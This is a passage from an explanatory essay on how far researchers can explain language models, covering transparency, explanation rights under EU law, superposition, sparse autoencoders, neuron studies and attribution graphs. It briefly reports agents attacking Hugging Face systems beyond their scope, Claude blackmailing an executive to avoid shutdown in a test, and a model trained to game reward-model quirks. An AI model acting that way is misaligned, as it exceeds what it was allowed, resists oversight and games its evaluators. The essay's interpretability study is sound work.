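Creel argues that each of the three kinds of transparency can exist without the others. In a small neural network, for example, a researcher who has the weights and an image can trace every neuron's response and work out how the network will classify the image. She still won't know why the classification is right, or how much each neuron contributed. She also knows the learning algorithm, since someone programmed it, but not the algorithm the network learned. When developers say they don't know how their models work, they mostly mean that they lack functional transparency about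 this learned algorithm.

Doboszewski and Elder also describe Florian Boge's distinction between how a network learns and what it learns. Researchers can know one without the other. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, mentions an image classifier that took snow as the sign of a wolf, because every wolf in its training photographs was standing in snow. Someone who discovers this knows something about what the classifier learned, even without knowing how training adjusted any particular weight. The theorem on subliminal learning is the opposite case, since it explains how a student's weights change but not which of the teacher's traits the student will pick up.

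### Explaining a model and explaining an output

A global explanation describes how a model works across all the inputs it might receive, while a local explanation describes why it gave a particular output for one input. Demichelis gives the example of a bank that might want to know which factors generally affect its model's loan decisions, or why the model rejected one applicant.

Researchers can sometimes explain a particular output without being able to explain how the model works as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why Llama 3.1 8B answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the strongest activations also responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model gave the right answer. This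 explained much of the mistake, but as *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* points out, it brought no one closer to knowing how a model holds a conversation.

A long list of such successes would not add up to a global explanation either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Creel similarly argues that understanding the only easy path through a program, such as one that leads straight to an error message, doesn't make the program transparent. A global explanation has to identify general rules or mechanisms that hold for inputs no one has tried.

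A complete global explanation of a model is enough to explain a particular output only if you also have a record of the run that produced it. A lender that knows its full scoring formula may be unable to explain a refusal because it has deleted the applicant's data. A scientist who understands a telescope's software perfectly may not know that a cosmic ray caused yesterday's strange reading.

The question "why did the model write this?" is also ambiguous. Doboszewski and Elder summarise Søgaard's distinction between knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and knowing why training gave its weights the values they have. Suppose a model writes "she" after "nurse". One answer would describe which words and activations raised the probability of "she" on this occasion. Another would mention the sentences about nurses in the training text. A developer who wants to correct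 this behaviour may need both answers.

### What doesn't follow

A model's outputs have causes, even though no one can fully explain how the model works. The weights and the input determine the probability of every possible next token, and any random choice among tokens follows those probabilities.

Developers can also replay a run if they have kept the weights, the full input, the settings and the random numbers. Chips may round numbers slightly differently, so an exact replay may require the same hardware and software. Researchers can then change a single word and run the model again, keeping everything else the same. No one can do this with a human recruiter, because she will remember the first CV when she reads the second.

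Concluding that a model must have hidden intentions would be just as wrong. An unexplained output could come from a scheme, a stereotype or a confusion about Bible verses. Amodei worries about models that deceive or seek power, but he accepts that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence of such behaviour, as well as hard to rule it out.

A claim that a model intended something needs evidence beyond the fact that we cannot fully explain how the model works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Investigators later read the reasoning that one agent had written. According to Axios, the agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Such a text may not reflect what drove the agent, but it is at least some evidence about the agent's aims.

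Finally, people can be responsible for a system they don't understand. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite even if they know nothing about the dog's brain. Similarly, a company chooses to release a model. If it knew that it couldn't predict how the model would behave, that doesn't excuse the company, because it was a reason to be more careful.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Language models are pretrained to predict text, and some people think that this is all they do, so there is no mystery to explain. Text prediction does explain some things, such as why the pronouns a model predicts for nurses match those in its training text.

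But the same description applies to models that behave very differently, so it can't explain how they differ. It fits all 100 versions of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues compared, although some versions stereotyped occupations much more strongly than others. GPT-4o was still predicting tokens after researchers trained it on insecure code and it began to recommend hitmen.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general version of this reply. If someone asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, an answer about quantum fields would be correct but useless, because the person wants to know about the gears. They think weights, activations and the training algorithm are also the wrong level for explaining a model's behaviour. They contrast such models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly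 what each number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence the effect of changing it.

A more reasonable objection is that people live comfortably with many things they understand only in outline. Amodei himself mentions economies and snowflakes. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, points out that scholars long ago recognised opacity of Humphreys's kind in nature, society and people's own minds, where people can observe what goes in and what comes out but many of the processes in between remain hidden. Amodei nevertheless calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Both can be right, because people are used to not fully understanding the weather or their neighbours, but they generally expect someone to know how a machine works.

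People can also have good reason to trust a method they can't explain. Doboszewski and Elder argue this for astronomers who want to use machine learning to turn radio telescope signals into images of black holes. In their view, astronomers can establish that such a method is reliable without knowing how it works internally, much as biologists could trust a microscope without knowing its optics. But they require that other methods provide independent checks on the results.

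People can check some of what language models produce. A programmer can run the code that a model has written, and a mathematician can check its proof. It is much harder to check a model's ranking of essays or job applicants, because no one has a list of the right answers. A good record on other tasks is weak evidence that judgments like these are sound, and knowing what the model responds to matters more.

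### Is there a rulebook to find?

Demichelis objects to the idea that models are simple. He thinks anyone who hopes to find complete rules inside a neural network will be disappointed, and that the reason lies in language rather than computing.

His argument starts from the fact that people can't state the rules for the words they use. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have responded by bringing him a plucked chicken. People still use the word "man" without difficulty because, as Ludwig Wittgenstein argued, they learn words by using them in various activities, not by applying definitions. Developers turned to neural networks because they couldn't write down rules for recognising a dog or translating a sentence, so it would be strange if the finished network contained those rules.

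Demichelis also compares the network to the linguist in a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or the position it is sitting in, and the linguist can only guess from context. The classifier that mistook snow for the mark of a wolf had the same problem, because snow and wolves always appeared together in its photographs. Engineers face the linguist's problem again when they try to work out what the network refers to.

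A third part of the argument is that any useful explanation of a model must leave something out. An explanation that left nothing out would be as complicated as the model, so it wouldn't help anyone understand it. Similarly, in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, cartographers make a map as large as the empire it depicts, and later generations find it useless.

This is a good argument against expecting a short and complete rulebook, but it doesn't show that explanations of models are arbitrary. The finding that a classifier relies on snow explains only part of its behavior, but it is correct, and a researcher can test it by pasting a wolf into a photo of a beach. Researchers can alter a network's inputs and activations, whereas Quine's linguist can only watch and question the speaker. Some parts of a network may also follow a definite procedure, as people do when they add two numbers, even if other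 parts work more like the everyday use of a word. Demichelis himself recommends partial interpretations, which he thinks researchers should develop with the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions.

### How much explanation is enough?

What a useful explanation may leave out depends on who needs it and why. Creel gives the example of physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, who have to discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions their detectors register each second. If a neural network does the sorting, some of them want to know why it keeps some collisions and discards others, partly to catch errors and partly because a classifier whose choices they can't explain would teach them little about new physics. Someone whose loan application a bank has refused needs to know whether the refusal was a mistake and what she can do about it, but she doesn't need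 a theory of the bank's model.

In a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses people's creditworthiness, the EU's highest court had to decide what such a person is entitled to know. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the company's automated assessment, although, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU court what the company had to tell her.

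The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. A legal summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that a full description of every step would not be enough either. The court therefore required an intelligible explanation, which it treated as different from a complete one.

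The court also suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a company rejects anyone who scores below 600, and a customer scores 570. If the company tells her that an unpaid bill from 2021 lowered her score by 40 points, she learns that she would have passed without it, and she can check whether the bill was hers. The explanation doesn't cover how the company treats people with mortgages, but she doesn't need to know that.

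A company could produce this kind of explanation for a language model by changing the customer's data and running the model again, without any global explanation. But suppose the model rejects people who have either an unpaid bill or a gap in employment, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a company that tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The company also couldn't make up a plausible reason, because the court asked for the principles "actually applied". The ruling concerned a credit assessment rather than a chatbot, and it doesn't settle how exact an account of a language model would have to be.

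Companies can't avoid the duty just by calling their methods trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National laws can't exempt all such explanations from the duty.

An explanation that satisfies a rejected customer may be of little use to people who worry about a model's safety. They want to know how the model will behave in situations that no one has tested, and they can learn little about that from an explanation of one refusal. For them, the lack of a global explanation is a serious problem even if every rejected customer gets a satisfactory answer.

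The EU's AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. Under *EU AI Act Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness and many used in recruitment. But lawmakers amended the act in June 2026, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The new right may therefore be of little practical use before then, although people can already rely on the GDPR.

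The AI Act places the duty to explain a decision on whoever used the AI system to make it, not on the company that built the system. An employer who ranks job applicants with a language model would have to explain the result to a rejected applicant, even if the model's developers could not say how the model works.

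## How much of a model's inner working can researchers read today?

To explain from the inside how an employer's model ranks job applicants, researchers would have to know what the numbers it computes stand for. Many interpretability researchers began by studying neurons.

A neuron in a language model is a unit inside a layer that computes a single number, its activation, from the current token's list of numbers. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the token's list. If each neuron were active for only one recognisable thing, such as a mention of children, researchers could read a model by labelling its neurons.

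### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons didn't seem to work like that. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they seemed to be the norm in language models. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two discouraging measurements from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small model for how well a person could explain them, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

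The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and these patterns overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks do this.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that a network has two neurons and must store three features, A, B and C, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). It can represent them as three arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

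A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The numbers in each pair are the activations of the first and second neurons, in that order. When several features are present, the network adds their arrows. It reads a feature back by taking the inner product of the sum with that feature's arrow. The inner product of any arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero, a standard operation called ReLU, which gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects the right two features but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and it detects nothing. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error interference.

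The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and ignore C. The table compares the average error of the two arrangements, assuming that the features occur independently. The error is the squared difference between each feature's true value and its reading, added up over the three features.

| How often each feature is present | Error if the network ignores C | Error with the triangle |
|---|---|---|
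| 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Most things a language model might need to represent are sparse. For example, few sentences mention kayaks or kidney disease.

Elhage and colleagues also calculate what share of a dimension each feature gets. Here, each of the three features gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds, and the shares add up to the two available dimensions. When the researchers trained networks to store 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

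The two neurons are confusing when viewed separately, because the first responds to all three features and the second becomes more active for B and less active for C. The features are distinct only as directions in the two neurons' combined activity.

These were tiny networks trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which results would carry over to real networks, and suspected that some of the neat geometry was specific to their model. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove that a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways such neurons can arise. In the simplest, a network has two features and two neurons, but the features' arrows lie diagonally between the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

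### What sparse autoencoders recover

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the separate directions. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It converts each activation pattern into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original pattern from that list. Training penalises it for poor copies and for using too many nonzero entries at once. Given (−0.5, 0.87) from the triangle, a good autoencoder would produce 0, 1, 0, which means B. Researchers then name each entry after looking at the texts that activate it. They found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet this way.

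Autoencoders copy a model's activations imperfectly, so replacing the activations at one layer with a copy makes the model's predictions worse. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that even with the best autoencoders of the time, the predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features in different layers interact requires several autoencoders at once, which could make the predictions worse still.

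Bushnaq thought that people outside the field had missed this because of how researchers reported the loss. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since a model's last improvements take far more computing power than its first. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this seemed true, though converting loss into computing power was difficult. He added that researchers didn't know how to evaluate sparse autoencoders. No one has a list of a real model's true features to check them against.

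*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, describes their team's shift over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and that suit their skills, and they measure progress by experiment. The team had already published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. A practical aim also avoids the problem of the missing list, because researchers can count how often a lie detector catches lies even if they don't understand the rest of the model.

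### The words a model is ready to use

Anthropic has since found a way to read part of a model without a complete list of features. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues look for activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, begins by calculating how a slight change to the activations at one layer would change the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a single table, J, for each layer. An activation pattern h then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

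scores = U × norm(Jh),

where norm rescales the numbers and U is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into token scores. The tokens with the highest scores form a short list of words. Averaging over many prompts separates what a pattern generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular text.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

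Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of the activations made up of these word patterns. No one at Anthropic designed it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space holds about 25 active concepts at a time and accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations.

The J-space has a large influence for its size. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of its internal representation with the corresponding part for another item. Replacing the J-space part, which accounts for about 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the rest did so in only 5 per cent.

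The lens can also show things the model doesn't write down. In the test where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive in this test, but it sometimes did when Anthropic suppressed the patterns related to being tested.

But much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. With the J-space removed, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but it could hardly do multi-step reasoning.

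An implicit judgment could well bypass it too. Choosing "she" after "nurse" is more like continuing a Spanish passage than naming its language, so a stereotype might affect the output without the lens showing any word that reveals it.

The lens detects only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they point out that many of the 25 concepts overlap and estimate that there are about six coherent ideas. Nanda, who also contributed to the commentary, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

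### Did researchers misread the neurons?

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the original reason for looking beyond neurons. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found what became the standard example of a network storing one feature in neurons for another. In InceptionV1, an early image model, a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons, where later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detected a V shape that both have in common.

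He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car. Under superposition, the smaller versions would be expected to pack unrelated things into the same neuron instead.

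This is good evidence that tangled neurons are not inevitable in an image model, but it is less direct evidence about the original InceptionV1, because the architecture had changed. So Cammarata also retrained the original design and watched its least readable neurons develop. He found that they came to respond to related things, a process he calls recursive generalization. In another case, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

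For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand about 2 to 4 per cent. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic but weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

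The contrast with 1.7 per cent in 2023 is striking, but the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### Can a description predict a neuron?

A person can think of a plausible label for almost anything, so a neuron's label is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do. Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire tested this in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token.

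They first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. If the weak activations matter so little, researchers can concentrate on explaining the strong ones. But Bushnaq's warning also applies, because a small rise in loss can hide a considerable drop in ability.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

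AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model judged the descriptions by using them to predict the neurons' behaviour.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Estimate the neuron's activation token by token, where it is strongly active | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off |
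| Write text that activates the neuron | Activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first test is fairly easy, since the word "Colorado" is enough to tell an article about Denver from a recipe. Telling it from passages about Utah would be harder. The second test is more demanding. Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the researchers measured how much the predictions improved when the judge's estimates replaced the missing activations. The improvement was 73 per cent of the most that any such replacement could achieve, though this figure applies only to strong activations.

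Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes checks by other groups more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

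### What other groups found

Earlier independent work gives the essay some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They then used neurons to trace the circuits behind particular behaviours.

Two weeks after the Goodfire paper, two Anthropic researchers published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron added "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

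Using the J-lens to interpret neurons' outputs, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different cases, so the John neuron, which responds to very different texts, doesn't contradict this finding. The J-lens works best for concepts with a one-token name, so it could miss a second contribution that no single word describes.

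Researchers have found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, and that they generally have to change many of them to make a model get the fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented related concepts. Researchers may therefore be able to read a fact even though no single neuron contains it.

Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice as a tool that needs no extra training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a company that only wanted to block harmful text would still do better to train a classifier. Neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

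The results are less encouraging for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent, the increase in the Goodfire paper. The share needed falls as models grow, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises.

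| Model family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Goodfire figure also leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, a group of neurons that the model uses for every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included this group, the model needed 12 per cent of its active neurons, rather than about 8 per cent, to stay within the same limit.

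Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, an account of how the model processes a single token would have about as many entries as the Oxford English Dictionary. Researchers would still have to work out which entries mattered and how they combined.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Several researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings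 of the best models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

They spoke in October, before the Goodfire paper and the work by Shone and Dunlap. Potts's complaint about a hunch is weaker now that there are measurements, but the other objections don't depend on whether the measurements are right.

Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent are shares of different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have one recognisable job. Hilton estimates how much of the model's working people understand, including what the neurons do together. Twenty neurons can be active or inactive in about a million combinations, and describing each neuron doesn't show what the model does with any given combination. The model may well treat most combinations in a regular way, but researchers would have to discover what that way is. Hilton's figure is also one person's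 estimate, and it would change greatly depending on how one divides a model's working into parts.

Cammarata conceded much of this. He said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not "a full solution", and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

Suppose researchers find a neuron in the employer's model that responds to gaps in a CV, and that the label "employment gap" describes this response perfectly. The model might use the neuron to lower an applicant's rank, work out the applicant's age or write a sympathetic rejection letter. The judgment lies in how later layers use the neuron's output, which the label doesn't reveal. Tigges and colleagues trace some of these connections, so their modes are more informative than a list of labels.

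Some of the disagreement about superposition may also concern different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token, but not in the neurons. All the layers share the residual stream, so it has much more to hold, while overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even though Elhage and colleagues described a real phenomenon.

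*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fail. It can be incomplete, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect what the network does, or it can be hard for people to understand. In AlexNet, an image model older than InceptionV1, explanations based on neurons did worse on both counts than explanations based on the main directions in which activations vary. That result may not hold for newer networks, but the distinction still applies. The Goodfire descriptions are easy to understand, and the missing 27 per cent in the second test measures how incomplete they are when neurons are replaced one at a time. Replacing thousands of neurons at once would be a much harder test, because small errors could add up.

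### What would a complete account predict?

Reproducing a model's behaviour on familiar text is a low standard, because people can often guess what a chatbot will do from the prompt. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, even a perfect list of active neurons adds little to a reader's prediction that the model will answer "Paris".

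The post suggests trying unusual inputs instead, such as gibberish, prompts designed to get round safety training, tokens known to make models behave oddly, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Descriptions based on ordinary text might fail on any of these, and safety researchers worry about such cases most.

A complete account would also let researchers predict how changing a model would affect its behaviour. With one, OpenAI could have known before anyone fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code that the model would start to recommend hitmen, and roughly how often. The account would have to cover very rare behaviour too, because one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time could miss something dangerous that a model does once in ten million conversations.

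A full explanation of the employer's model would predict how many places an applicant loses for a two-year career gap, whether nurses lose as many as accountants, and which neurons someone would have to switch off to stop the model penalizing gaps. For now, she would learn more by changing the CVs and running the model again.

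## How can a single output be explained from inside the model?

To explain a single output, researchers often start as the employer did, by changing a detail of the input. They then look inside the model to see how that detail affected the output.

### Changing the input, then the activations

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to explain a mistake by Google's Gemma-3-27B. The model had to explain an animation script that included a function for picking a random whole number. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies.

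The script called the two inputs "max" and "min". When Karvonen and colleagues renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 replies. The names "upper" and "lower" also misled it, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

An AI agent designed and ran these experiments. It investigated thousands of other odd outputs the same way, usually for a dollar or two each. But the agent has to guess which detail might matter, and an edit can change more than one thing. Some outputs also change for no apparent reason, as when a slightly different prompt gives a story's main character the name Anna instead of Sarah.

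To find out what happens between the input and the output, researchers can change activations. Suppose a model gives an applicant with a career gap 60 points, and gives the same applicant 80 points without the gap. Researchers record both runs. They then repeat the run with the gap, but at one layer and one token they copy in the activations from the other run. If the score rises to 75, the activations at that point carry

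(75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75,

or three-quarters of the gap's effect. This technique, called activation patching, shows where an effect passes through the model. It doesn't show what the numbers at that point represent, or which steps led to them.

### Drawing the steps behind an answer

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and how they affected each other.

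The researchers first train a substitute for the model's neurons. Its features are like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to compute the neurons' output from their input, not just to copy activations. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features. On its own, a substitute imitates the model only roughly. In tests on a smaller model, the best one chose the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts, although the tests left out the easiest tokens.

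The researchers then make the substitute's output exactly match the original's on the one prompt they want to explain. Wherever the substitute's internal values differ from the original's, they add an error term equal to the difference. They also copy the original's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. No one can interpret the error terms, but their size indicates how much of the computation the features miss.

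The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edges are arrows that represent direct causal effects within the substitute. The strength of an edge is

effect = a × w,

where a is the activation of the node it comes from and w is the weight of the connection. Adding up all the edges that lead to a feature gives the feature's total input. Suppose that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 3. If a "capital" feature contributes 2 and an error term −0.5, the total is 4.5, and most of it comes from "Texas".

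Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. They then group features with related meanings by hand, which makes the graph readable but makes the final diagram depend partly on their judgment.

### From Dallas to Austin

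Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have associated Dallas directly with Austin.

The graph contains both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate the features that promote "Austin". On the shorter route, edges run directly from Dallas to Austin.

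Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers had to check it against Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

They then tried swapping one state for another. They ran the sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. In the original sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the sentence still mentioned Dallas. A simple association between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain this. The researchers could also swap in places that were not US states, but they had to activate the features for some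 of these more strongly.

Haiku often reaches an answer by several routes at once. When it adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the size of the sum, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would suggest, so they advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

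Lindsey and colleagues found the same kind of overlap behind a preference. They studied a version of Haiku that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed quirks of the programs that score AI answers, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features representing the quirks contributed to this answer, but ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, contributed more. Training had apparently linked these directly to chocolate. Even so, suppressing the quirk features changed the answer to "vegetables". Someone who knew about only one of these routes could disable it and easily think they had removed the preference when they hadn't.

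### Where the graphs fail

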